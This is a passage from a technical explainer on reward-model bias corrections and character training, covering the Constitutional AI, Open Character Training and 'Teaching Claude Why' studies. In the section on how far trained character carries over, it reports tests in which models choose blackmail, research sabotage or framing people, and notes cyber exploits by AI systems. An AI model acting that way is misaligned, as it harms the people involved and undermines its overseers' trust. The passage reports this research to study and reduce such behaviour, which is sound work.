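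Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. They think that when training could no longer raise the reward through length, it did so through confidence instead. This is plausible, since Skywork-V2-8B strongly penalises hedged answers, and hedges also add tokens. But they did not test whether confident replies earned more reward during these runs.

The explanation also does not account for most of the damage. The gap between average confidence and accuracy widened by 19 points, and 15 of those came from lower accuracy. Stating a higher probability does not make an answer wrong, so the penalty must have harmed the model's factual answers in some other way that multiple-choice questions do not detect. The size of the loss is also uncertain, since the 95 per cent interval for accuracy at λ = 8 runs from 29 to 52 per cent. The experiment covers only one chat model, one reward model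 and one set of prompts.

### The possible outcomes of a correction

Lamparth and colleagues classify a correction by comparing a chat model trained on the original reward with one trained on the corrected reward. They check whether true quality changed and whether any unwanted trait other than the target changed.

| Quality | No other unwanted trait changed | Another unwanted trait changed |
|---|---|---|
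| Better | Successful correction | Contaminated success |
| Unchanged | No visible effect | Neutral substitution |
| Worse | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

The researchers classify the λ = 8 runs as harmful substitution, using TriviaQA accuracy as the measure of quality. Overcorrection may occur because the correction is too strong or because it removes something useful, such as the extra information in longer answers. Repeating the training with weaker corrections distinguishes these causes, since quality should improve at some lower setting if the correction was only too strong. The researchers add another category for corrections whose outcome depends on the data used to fit them. For example, a length correction fitted to human labels might succeed where one fitted to a judge model's labels fails.

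Nearly any correction changes other traits slightly, so the researchers count a change as zero if it is within measurement error. Small studies have larger measurement error, so they can miss real changes to other traits.

### Why a fixed test set cannot tell removal from relocation

Developers usually check a corrected reward model on a fixed set of replies, often written by other models. Lamparth and colleagues proved that no score computed from such a set can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a contaminated success, a substitution or an overcorrection, even if the true quality of every reply is known.

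This is because training acts on the chat model's own replies, where traits may be related differently than in the test set. In the proof, a reward model adds one point for each standard deviation of length, confidence and quality, and the correction removes the reward for length. These three features are unrelated in the test set, so the correction looks perfect there. The table shows how four starting models change, in standard deviations, when β = 1.

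| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | Successful correction |
| +0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | Contaminated success |
| +0.5 | Slightly positive | −0.5 | Slightly lower | Harmful substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | Overcorrection |

The reward model, the correction and every test score are the same in all four rows. Under the covariance formula, removing the reward for length also reverses that reward's effect on any trait that correlates with length in the model's replies. If a model's longer replies hedge more, length and confidence are negatively correlated, so removing the reward for length makes its replies more confident.

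The exception is when the test replies come from the starting model. Weighting each reply by exp(r/β) then predicts the trained model's behaviour, as in the size check, but the prediction becomes unreliable when training concentrates on replies that the starting model rarely writes.

Otherwise the investigator has to measure both trained models' replies. Lamparth and colleagues also proved that these measurements are enough to identify the outcome, but their proof assumes the investigator can measure true quality and knows which traits to watch.

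Lamparth and colleagues found a practical example in a published correction, the same one that reversed FsfairX's preferences in Shinoda and colleagues' tests. The correction fits a curve of score against length over all replies and subtracts that curve from the scores. Lamparth and colleagues applied it to the five reward models from the padding study, and each model then chose the best of 64 replies to general requests. Over all replies, the average correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N compares only replies to the same prompt, and among those the correlation's average size rose from 0.103 to 0.116. The table compares this correction with removing a direction. The win rates are adjusted for length and measured against replies chosen with the uncorrected scores.

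| Reward model | Correlation before | After subtracting the curve | After removing the direction | Win rate, curve | Win rate, direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | +0.168 | +0.048 | +0.005 | 50.4% | 54.4% |
| Allen AI, Llama-based | −0.061 | −0.099 | −0.011 | 48.7% | 46.2% |
| Skywork-V2-8B | +0.134 | −0.065 | +0.087 | 50.1% | 51.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-8B | +0.065 | −0.138 | +0.032 | 48.2% | 51.7% |
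| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-0.6B | +0.088 | −0.228 | +0.041 | 51.2% | 51.8% |

Subtracting the curve reversed the preference in three models, likely because the curve also reflects differences in score between prompts. Removing the direction worked better on four of the five models but made the Allen AI model's choices worse.

### Thirty published fixes

Lamparth and colleagues then examined 30 published methods for correcting reward preferences. None had enough reported evidence to show that it had removed a bias without moving it elsewhere.

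- Five reduced quality in at least one setting. For two of these, including Fein and colleagues' projection, the evidence comes from the best-of-N tests above.
- Twelve improved the replies of a trained or selected policy but did not track enough other traits to rule out substitution.
- Thirteen did not measure the correction's own effect on the quality of a policy's replies.

None of the studies measured the resulting chat model's stated confidence, the trait that changed in the GRPO runs. The fixes may still have worked, and many probably did more good than harm.

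A few of the surveyed studies recorded side effects. One gave less weight to certain preference pairs to make a reward model less sensitive to style. The model's accuracy on one set of easy safety comparisons then fell by 44 points, because the reweighting had reduced the influence of pairs in which a long, helpful answer beat a short refusal. Another method increased refusals of harmless requests by 0.1 to 0.7 points.

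A length penalty might also favour replies that agree with the user. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 replies from eight models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be in the wrong. Replies that endorsed the person's behaviour were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after accounting for the model and the post. However, a length penalty had no clear effect on sycophancy in the GRPO runs.

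### When correcting one trait causes another

In the GRPO runs, the λ = 8 model became overconfident, but confidence did not rise in the λ = 0 runs, which used the same reward model, Skywork-V2-8B. An investigator who saw only the λ = 8 model might find that Skywork-V2-8B penalises hedging and wrongly blame the overconfidence on that preference alone. The λ = 0 runs show that if the preference contributed, it did so only in combination with the length penalty.

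Paired rewrites may not reveal such a cause. In the proof, the reward for confidence is the same before and after the correction, yet confidence changes because it accompanies length. An investigator who finds a new trait in a release should therefore check what the developer recently corrected. Training again without that correction directly tests whether it caused the trait. If the trait disappears, weakening the correction may be a better remedy than penalizing the new trait, which could shift the problem to yet another trait.

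### A procedure for testing a correction

Lamparth and colleagues recommend checking length, confidence and sycophancy at a minimum, using replies from policies optimised on the corrected reward. Combined with the checks for tracing a trait, their advice leads to this procedure:

1. **Choose the traits in advance.** Besides the target, count length, stated confidence, agreement with mistaken users, hedging, formatting and refusals. An automated search of the reward model can suggest others.
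2. **Choose a separate measure of quality.** Include free-form factual questions, since multiple-choice scores missed the loss in the GRPO runs. A judge model should not use the same criteria as the reward.
3. **Check the edit before training.** Run paired rewrites on the total reward, using the prompts where the trait appears. Compare the spread of scores before and after, because halving every score has the same effect as doubling β and would weaken every trait the reward supports. GRPO largely avoids this problem when it divides rewards by their standard deviation within each prompt.
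4. **Start with best-of-N.** Draw perhaps 64 replies per prompt, let the original and corrected rewards each choose from the same set, and count every trait in the winners. This is cheap and can expose a reversed preference.
5. **Then train.** Use the original reward, the corrected reward and a placebo, with several seeds each. To confirm the cause of a trait, train for as long, and with the same β, as when the trait first appeared. A shorter run can detect side effects but cannot rule them out.
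6. **Repeat with another starting model.** It should come from a different family, because the traits that accompany each other may differ.
7. **Vary the strength.** If quality falls, try a quarter, a half and three quarters of the correction.

The result applies only to the listed traits. Training small models this way takes modest compute. Lamparth and colleagues, for example, ran each of their training experiments on a single GPU.

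## Designing rewards to give a model a chosen character

The tests that show what a reward favours can also help a developer design one. A reward for a chosen manner can teach something else, as OpenAI's reward for a playful personality taught ChatGPT to mention goblins. A careful design goes through six steps:

1. Describe the trait in terms an observer can count.
2. Write criteria that tell a judge model which of two replies is better.
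3. Test the judge with paired rewrites.
4. Set the weight of the new signal against the others.
5. Train the policy.
6. Check traits that nobody meant to change.

The worked example below is for an assistant that is warm but willing to disagree. These traits are hard to combine, since the models that Ibrahim and colleagues trained to sound warmer also made more mistakes.

### Describing the trait

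A developer could count a reply as disagreeing if it plainly states that a particular claim or plan of the user's is mistaken. "Some of this may be wrong" would not count, because it doesn't identify a claim. The developer could count a reply as warm if it responds to something the user said about their own situation, such as a deadline or a bereavement.

The test prompts should include false claims, true claims and matters of judgement. An assistant that disputed everything would score perfectly on the false claims, so the developer also needs to check how often it disputes true ones. On matters of judgement, such as whether to leave a secure job, the developer could measure the share of replies that give a view and a reason for it. The developer should measure warmth separately in replies that agree and replies that disagree, because an assistant might be warm only when it agrees.

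### Writing criteria and finding their loopholes

Each draft criterion below has a loophole, meaning that a reply can win without having the intended quality.

| Draft criterion | Loophole | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the warmer reply | Compliments, emoji and exclamation marks | Choose the reply that responds more accurately to the user's situation, and ignore praise |
| Choose the reply that is more willing to disagree | Disputing true claims or quibbling over details | If the user's main claim is false, choose the reply that says so; if it is true, choose the reply that accepts it |
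| Choose the reply that disagrees more gently | Burying the correction under reassurance | Choose the reply whose correction a hurried reader is less likely to miss |
| Choose the reply that explains its disagreement better | Piling up reasons, which favours long replies | Compare only the strongest reason in each reply |
| Choose the reply that leaves the decision to the user | Saying "it's up to you" and giving no view | Choose the reply that gives a view and then leaves the decision to the user |

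The policy can exploit the repairs too. The third could teach it to open every correction with "Actually, no". To find such problems before training, the developer can sample several hundred replies to each prompt and read the ones the judge ranks highest. If the same phrase keeps appearing in those replies across unrelated prompts, reinforcement learning will probably make it more common.

The second repair works only if the judge knows whether the claim is true. The developer can use claims already verified as true or false and tell the judge which each one is.

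### Testing the judge

For each message containing a false claim, the developer needs four versions of a reply: a warm correction, a plain correction, a warm agreement and a plain agreement. The judge compares each pair of replies in both orders, in case it favours whichever comes first. The results below are invented.

| Comparison | How often the judge chose the first |
|---|---|
| Warm correction against plain correction | 85% |
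| Plain correction against plain agreement | 92% |
| Plain correction against warm agreement | 55% |

The first two results look good, but the third shows that the judge picks a false statement almost half the time if it is warm enough. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, the 85 per cent preference for warmth corresponds to a score difference of 1.73, and the 92 per cent preference for being right corresponds to 2.44. If the two effects were additive, a plain correction would outscore a warm agreement by 0.71 and win 67 per cent of the time. The actual figure is lower, so this judge rewards warmth more in replies that agree.

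One remedy is to have the judge first check whether each reply handles the claim correctly, and compare warmth only when both do. The developer should then repeat the test with true claims, where the warm agreement should win.

Reading a sample of the rewrites is important here too, because a language model may weaken a correction when asked to make it warmer. The judge would then be right to prefer the plain version.

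### Setting the weight

Suppose the developer adds the character score to an existing helpfulness score:

total reward = r_helpful + w · c

Here c is 1 if a reply corrects a false claim and 0 if it agrees, and w is the weight. Suppose also that the helpfulness model scores agreement 0.5 points higher, that 40 per cent of replies correct the user before training, and that β is 0.5. Training to the optimum gives these shares:

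| Weight w | Net reward for correcting | Share of replies that correct the user |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | −0.25 | 29% |
| 0.5 | 0 | 40% |
| 1.0 | +0.5 | 64% |
| 1.5 | +1.0 | 83% |

With a weight of 0.25, corrections become less common even though the developer rewards them. A developer who saw only the final model might conclude that the criteria had failed, when in fact the weight was too small. But a larger weight also amplifies all the judge's other preferences, including any loopholes the developer missed.

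A weighted sum can also favour a reply that is strong in one quality but weak in another. Suppose a judge scores warmth and candour from 0 to 1. Reply A gets 1.0 for warmth and 0.2 for candour, while reply B gets 0.5 and 0.6. Adding the scores favours A, by 1.2 to 1.1. If the character needs both qualities, it is better to multiply the scores, because a low score on either one pulls down the product. B then wins by 0.30 to 0.20.

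### Reward models with a score for each attribute

Some reward models produce separate scores that a developer can weight. For its HelpSteer2 dataset, the chip company NVIDIA had people rate replies from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. A reward model trained on these ratings predicts all five, and the developer combines them:

r = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₅a₅

Each a is the predicted rating for one attribute. A negative weight on verbosity makes the total favour shorter replies, and the developer can change this weight without retraining the reward model. ArmoRM, which appeared in the earlier tests of formatting and confidence, predicts 19 ratings. A small additional network chooses the weights for each prompt, so safety can count for more on a dangerous request than on a request for a recipe.

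Separate scores make a preference easier to trace because the developer can see which score rose. However, a score with a label such as "correctness" may respond to things other than what raters were asked to judge. ArmoRM strongly favoured bold text despite having separate scores. If bold text raises every attribute score a little, no set of positive weights will remove the preference.

The developer can test for this with the same four versions of each reply. Making a reply warmer should raise the warmth score and leave the candour score unchanged. If both rise, the candour score partly measures warmth, and giving it more weight will not produce the intended character.

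### Training and checking for side effects

Reinforcement learning can strengthen a trait only if the policy already shows it sometimes. If one reply in 200 is both warm and openly critical, a GRPO group of eight replies will contain no such reply 96 per cent of the time, and comparing replies within that group gives no training signal for the combination. SFT on a few hundred good examples can raise the rate first.

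After training, the developer repeats the counts from the first step on new prompts and checks for the same side effects as after a correction. A fixed list of traits will miss changes that nobody thought of, so a broader survey helps.

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* (2026) analysed 300,000 real conversations and compressed thousands of values that Claude expressed into four axes, including one from emotional warmth to rigour. Because each Claude model had slightly different character training, Anthropic hopes eventually to link differences on these axes to differences in training.

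The warmth axis would only partly suit the worked example. An assistant that had become warmer and less rigorous would move along it, which would warn the developer. But an assistant that had gained equally in warmth and rigour, as intended, might not move at all, so the developer would still need the separate counts.

### Preference labels from written principles

In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic introduced Constitutional AI, a two-stage method that trains a model on comparisons a language model makes using written principles.

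In the first stage, the model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer using one of the principles, and rewrites it. SFT then trains a model on the rewritten answers.

In the second, the fine-tuned model writes two replies to each prompt. Another language model receives both replies and a principle drawn at random from the list, then answers a multiple-choice question about which reply fits the principle better. The researchers use the probabilities it assigns to the two options as the label. They train a reward model on these labels and human judgements of helpfulness, then use it for reinforcement learning.

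Probabilities carry more information than a simple choice. If q is the probability that reply A is better, the training penalty is:

loss = −q log σ(r(A) − r(B)) − (1 − q) log σ(r(B) − r(A))

With q = 0.8, the penalty is lowest when reply A scores 1.39 points more than reply B. With q = 1, a larger gap always lowers the penalty, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. When Bai and colleagues let the judging model reason before it answered, most of its probabilities were close to 0 or 100 per cent. They limited these to between 40 and 60 per cent, which kept the target gap to at most about 0.4 points.

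The method also produced an early example of an unwanted mannerism. With too much training, the policy responded harshly to harmful requests or added stock reassurance such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". No principle called for that reassurance, but it presumably did well when responses were compared for care and harmlessness. The researchers rewrote some principles to discourage harsh replies.

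### Claude's character

In June 2024, Anthropic described using a variant of this method to train Claude's character. Researchers wrote a list of traits in the first person. One trait, similar to the worked example, was about telling people the truth instead of what they want to hear. Claude then generated messages relevant to each trait, such as questions about its values, and wrote several replies that matched the traits. It ranked the replies by how well they matched, and Anthropic trained a preference model on the rankings.

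Researchers chose the traits and checked how each one changed the model's behaviour, but people did not label the replies. Anthropic wanted the traits to nudge Claude's general behaviour rather than serve as fixed rules. The company's description does not include how often Claude showed the traits before and after training, so outsiders cannot tell how much of Claude's manner came from this stage.

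A model that both writes and ranks the replies may treat long, balanced answers as a sign of open-mindedness. It would then rank them highly for that trait, and training would make them more common. Testing how the model ranks pairs of replies rewritten to differ only in length or hedging would reveal this before training.

Anthropic has since published a much longer document, *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026), which describes the values and behaviour it intends for Claude. The company says the text plays a crucial role in training and directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but acknowledges that the behaviour might not always match it. On the *Scaling Laws* podcast, Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss its use in both supervised learning and reinforcement learning. A trait that matches the constitution could therefore have come from either stage.

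### An open method for training character

Laboratories have published few details of how they train character. In *Open Character Training*, Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) released a complete method with its data and models. They gave 11 personas to each of three small open models (4 to 8 billion parameters).

Each persona starts from a constitution of about ten first-person statements. Two personas resemble the halves of the worked example. "Flourishing" is candid, tells hard truths and puts the good of humanity first. "Loving" is gentle, validates feelings and offers hopeful support.

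The first stage of training uses DPO. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answers a set of prompts in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. Its answers become the chosen replies, and the small model's answers to the same prompts, generated without the constitution, become the rejected replies. The prompts include general ones and others written to bring out each statement in the constitution.

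In the second stage, the model trained with DPO writes about itself. It produces 10,000 answers to prompts such as a request for a Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 conversations in which it writes both sides. SFT on these 12,000 texts is meant to teach the model details of the character that the constitution leaves out.

The researchers tested whether models kept their persona when instructed to drop it. They added requests such as "respond in a natural, genuine way" to 500 prompts and trained a classifier to predict the persona behind each reply. Models that had only a system prompt often went back to sounding like an ordinary assistant. Activation steering, which adds a fixed direction to a model's internal activity as it writes, preserved the persona well in Llama and Gemma but poorly in Qwen. The full training method did best on average.

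The table gives results from two further tests. In one, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation and the trained model wrote the second. The F1 score measures how well the classifier recognised the persona, where 1 is perfect. In the other test, a judge model chose the more coherent of two replies.

| Test | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona recognised, DPO only (F1) | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.84 |
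| Persona recognised, both stages (F1) | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.95 |
| Full method judged more coherent than system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Full method judged more coherent than steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Full method judged more coherent than DPO only | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

The advantage over a system prompt is large for Llama and Qwen. For Gemma, the figure is 56.5 per cent with a standard error of 6.2 points, so the two methods may be equally coherent. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, also wrote the chosen replies, so it may favour text that resembles its own.

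### Finding out which traits changed

Maiya and colleagues also built a survey of unintended changes. A system prompt offers the model two traits out of about 150, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and tells it to adopt one without announcing the choice. A judge model reads the reply and decides which trait the model picked. After 25,000 such replies, the researchers calculated an Elo score for each trait, as chess federations do for players:

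P(trait A chosen over trait B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(E_A − E_B)/400))

This is the Bradley-Terry formula on a different scale. The model chooses a trait with a 200-point lead over another 76 per cent of the time.

The flourishing and loving constitutions both made traits such as arrogance less common. The flourishing constitution also made the model more ethical and less sycophantic, while the loving one made it gentler and more contemplative. A constitution for the worked example would need statements from both, and this survey could show whether the gentler statements had brought sycophancy back.

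The three models' trait rankings had an average correlation of 0.44 before training and 0.87 after training on the loving constitution. The researchers describe this as different models converging on the same character. However, the models may also have converged on GLM's manner. For all three models, GLM wrote the chosen reply in every DPO pair with the constitution, and the small model wrote the rejected reply without it, so the replies differed in author as well as persona. Having GLM also write the rejected replies, without the constitution, would separate the effect of the persona from that of the author.

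The researchers report that training had little effect on general ability except for a deliberately malicious persona, but their figures show another exception. On TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, Qwen's score fell from 54.7 to 47.9 per cent with the flourishing persona and to 47.4 with the loving one (each figure has a standard error of about 1.2 points). The other two models' TruthfulQA scores changed much less, and Qwen's score on WinoGrande, a test of common-sense reasoning, rose by more than 10 points. A developer who wanted a candid assistant would need to look into a drop like the one on TruthfulQA, because the assistant has to know what is true to tell users hard truths.

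### How far trained character carries over

A character is of limited use if it appears only in conversations like those used in training. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested how far good conduct carries over to new situations. Their tests put a model in a fictional dilemma where it can reach its goal by committing blackmail, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The tests measured harmful actions, so the results apply to a model's manner only by analogy.

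The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the harmful option, averaged over the three tests, after further training on different data.

| Added training data | Size in tokens | Harmful choices |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Dilemmas like the tests, with replies that avoid the harmful option | 30 million | 15% |
| The same kind of dilemmas, with replies that also reason about ethics | 30 million | about 3% |
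| A larger set of the same kind | 85 million | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face a dilemma themselves | 3 million | about 1% |

Examples of good behaviour had a small effect on their own, even though they closely resembled the tests. Adding the reasons for the behaviour had a much larger effect. To get those reasons, Kutasov and colleagues added instructions about ethics to the system prompt when they generated the replies, then removed the instructions before training.

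The advice data produced the most surprising result. In it, the model only talks to a user who faces a dilemma, whereas in the tests the model acts on its own and faces the dilemma itself. Training on the advice data still worked as well as training on the largest set of test-like examples, with about one twenty-eighth as much data, and the resulting model did better on a broader automated assessment.

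Improving the replies mattered more than improving the prompts. The researchers had Claude revise each draft reply to fit the relevant part of the constitution. The rate of harmful choices was 19 per cent without this revision, compared with 2 per cent without the step that improved the prompts.

They also tried selecting training examples with the preference model Anthropic used for reinforcement learning, but this worked worse than using a judge model told to reject harmful choices. They think the preference model, like Claude at the time, was bad at judging what to do in these situations. A developer who uses an existing reward model to pick examples of a new character could have the same problem.

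In a separate experiment, the researchers trained a base model on documents about Claude's constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well. The blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent. This result can't be compared directly with the result from the advice data, because the starting model and the test were different. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning on harmlessness, which is evidence that training on a reward doesn't necessarily erase a character taught earlier.

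Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that such documents can also change what a model learns from later examples. They trained two models on different documents about the models' intended values, then fine-tuned both on the same examples, and the models adopted different values. The same SFT examples or reward could therefore produce different traits in two models whose earlier training differed.

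### Why character training can still generalise poorly

Seven months later, Lindsey (2026), from the same company, gave a less encouraging assessment. He wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

The two accounts are compatible. Kutasov and colleagues found the same failure when they trained on cases like the test. The measured rate fell, but results on broader audits did not improve as much. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was trained this way and almost never blackmailed anyone in the test, yet it misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. The advice data and the constitution documents were the exceptions, and the researchers found them after trying many alternatives.

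Even the best results cover a limited range. After training on the constitution, the model described its own beliefs differently from "Claude's" beliefs, so it had learned about the character without fully adopting it. Kutasov and colleagues warn that their tests cannot rule out harmful behaviour in other situations. Anthropic has used these methods on every production model since Opus 4.5. Lindsey lists cyber exploits against real people and systems among the recent unwanted behaviour of Claude and other AI systems.

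A developer should therefore expect a trained character to appear in fewer situations than it seems to, and should test it on kinds of conversation not used in training. In the worked example, training could use factual mistakes and personal decisions, and the tests could use code reviews, long conversations and other languages. If the assistant politely corrects a wrong date but approves a dangerous change to a database, it has learned a way of handling factual mistakes rather than a general character.

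### OpenAI's retreat from detailed style guidance

OpenAI publishes its intentions for its models' behaviour in a document called the Model Spec. An earlier version had a section on being approachable, which OpenAI summarised as a default style that is "warm, empathetic, and helpful". Another section covered formatting, including details such as neat bullet points.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. The revision also retired much of the detailed style guidance, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains the new structure: as models become more capable and take more consequential actions, they need to understand people's intentions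 and values well enough to use good judgement where their instructions don't cover the situation. OpenAI is also exploring training methods that teach models why the principles matter, which resembles what Kutasov and colleagues did.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions of the spec and found the overall approach much the same. He objected to the removal of sections on loving humanity and being curious, arguing that these are not matters of style. In his view, the document still consists of rules of action, whereas Claude's constitution emphasises character. He also criticised many of the new examples for having obvious answers, which teach a model little about hard cases. Similarly, if one reply in a preference pair is warm and correct while the other is rude and wrong, the label does not show how to weigh warmth against correctness.

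Retiring a passage from a public document does not show that the reward changed. OpenAI may still use the old criteria in training, or may have stopped using them earlier. If ChatGPT's formatting changes after October 2026, the revision gives investigators a reason to suspect that a change in the reward caused it, but they would still need to run the usual checks.

### Specific behaviours or general principles

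Rewards for specific behaviours are easier to check than rewards for broad traits. In OpenAI's rule-based rewards, for example, a judge can reliably tell whether a refusal contains an apology, and if apologies become too common, the developer knows which rule to change. People are also more likely to agree on whether a reply corrected a date than on whether it showed care.

A specific reward rule also applies in cases its author did not intend. For example, a policy rewarded for mentioning the user's situation may add a sympathetic remark when asked to convert units. Each correction adds another rule, and the policy may learn to satisfy all of them with stock phrases.

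General principles cover situations that nobody listed, and the advice experiment shows that training on reasons can carry over to very different tests. But a model has to interpret these principles, and its interpretation may reward agreeing with mistaken users, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues' criteria for social harmony did. Such a preference is harder to trace because it isn't written in the principle.

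Kundu and colleagues at Anthropic compared the two approaches in 2023. Training with the single principle "do what's best for humanity" reduced several kinds of harmful behaviour without a rule for each one, but longer, more detailed constitutions gave finer control over particular harms.

The evidence favours using principles and reasons to teach a character that should hold in unfamiliar situations, and using specific behaviours to test it. Specific rewards are still better where the desired form is known and rarely depends on context, such as a brief apology in a refusal. Both conclusions are tentative for conversational manner, because the best comparison measured blackmail and sabotage, mostly in models trained with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). A direct test would train the same model to be warm but willing to disagree, once with specific rewards and once with principles, and compare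 the results on unfamiliar kinds of conversation.

### When a system prompt or SFT is enough

A system prompt is the better tool when the character belongs to one product or when users can choose it. It takes effect at once, and the developer can remove it just as quickly. It also avoids the risk that a trait rewarded under one prompt will appear under others. Its main weakness is that users can often persuade the model to drop the character, as Maiya and colleagues found. That may not matter for a playful tone, but it does for a willingness to disagree, because a user who dislikes being corrected may well tell the assistant to stop.

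The choice between prompting and training also depends on the model. Gemma followed a persona in its system prompt almost as coherently as it did after training, so a developer should try a prompt first and measure how far the prompt falls short.

SFT suits a trait that the policy rarely shows but that people or a stronger model can demonstrate. For example, Ibrahim and colleagues made models warmer with a small set of rewritten messages. SFT also lets a developer read every example before training, which is worthwhile because the model will learn whatever else the examples have in common.

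Adding a reward for the chosen character is worth the extra risk when good replies are easier to recognise than to write, or when another reward discourages that character. For example, if the helpfulness score is higher for replies that agree with the user, reinforcement learning may make the model less willing to disagree than it was after SFT. The developer can check by measuring how often the model disagrees after SFT and again after reinforcement learning with only the existing rewards. If the rate doesn't fall, the developer doesn't need to add a separate reward for the new character.
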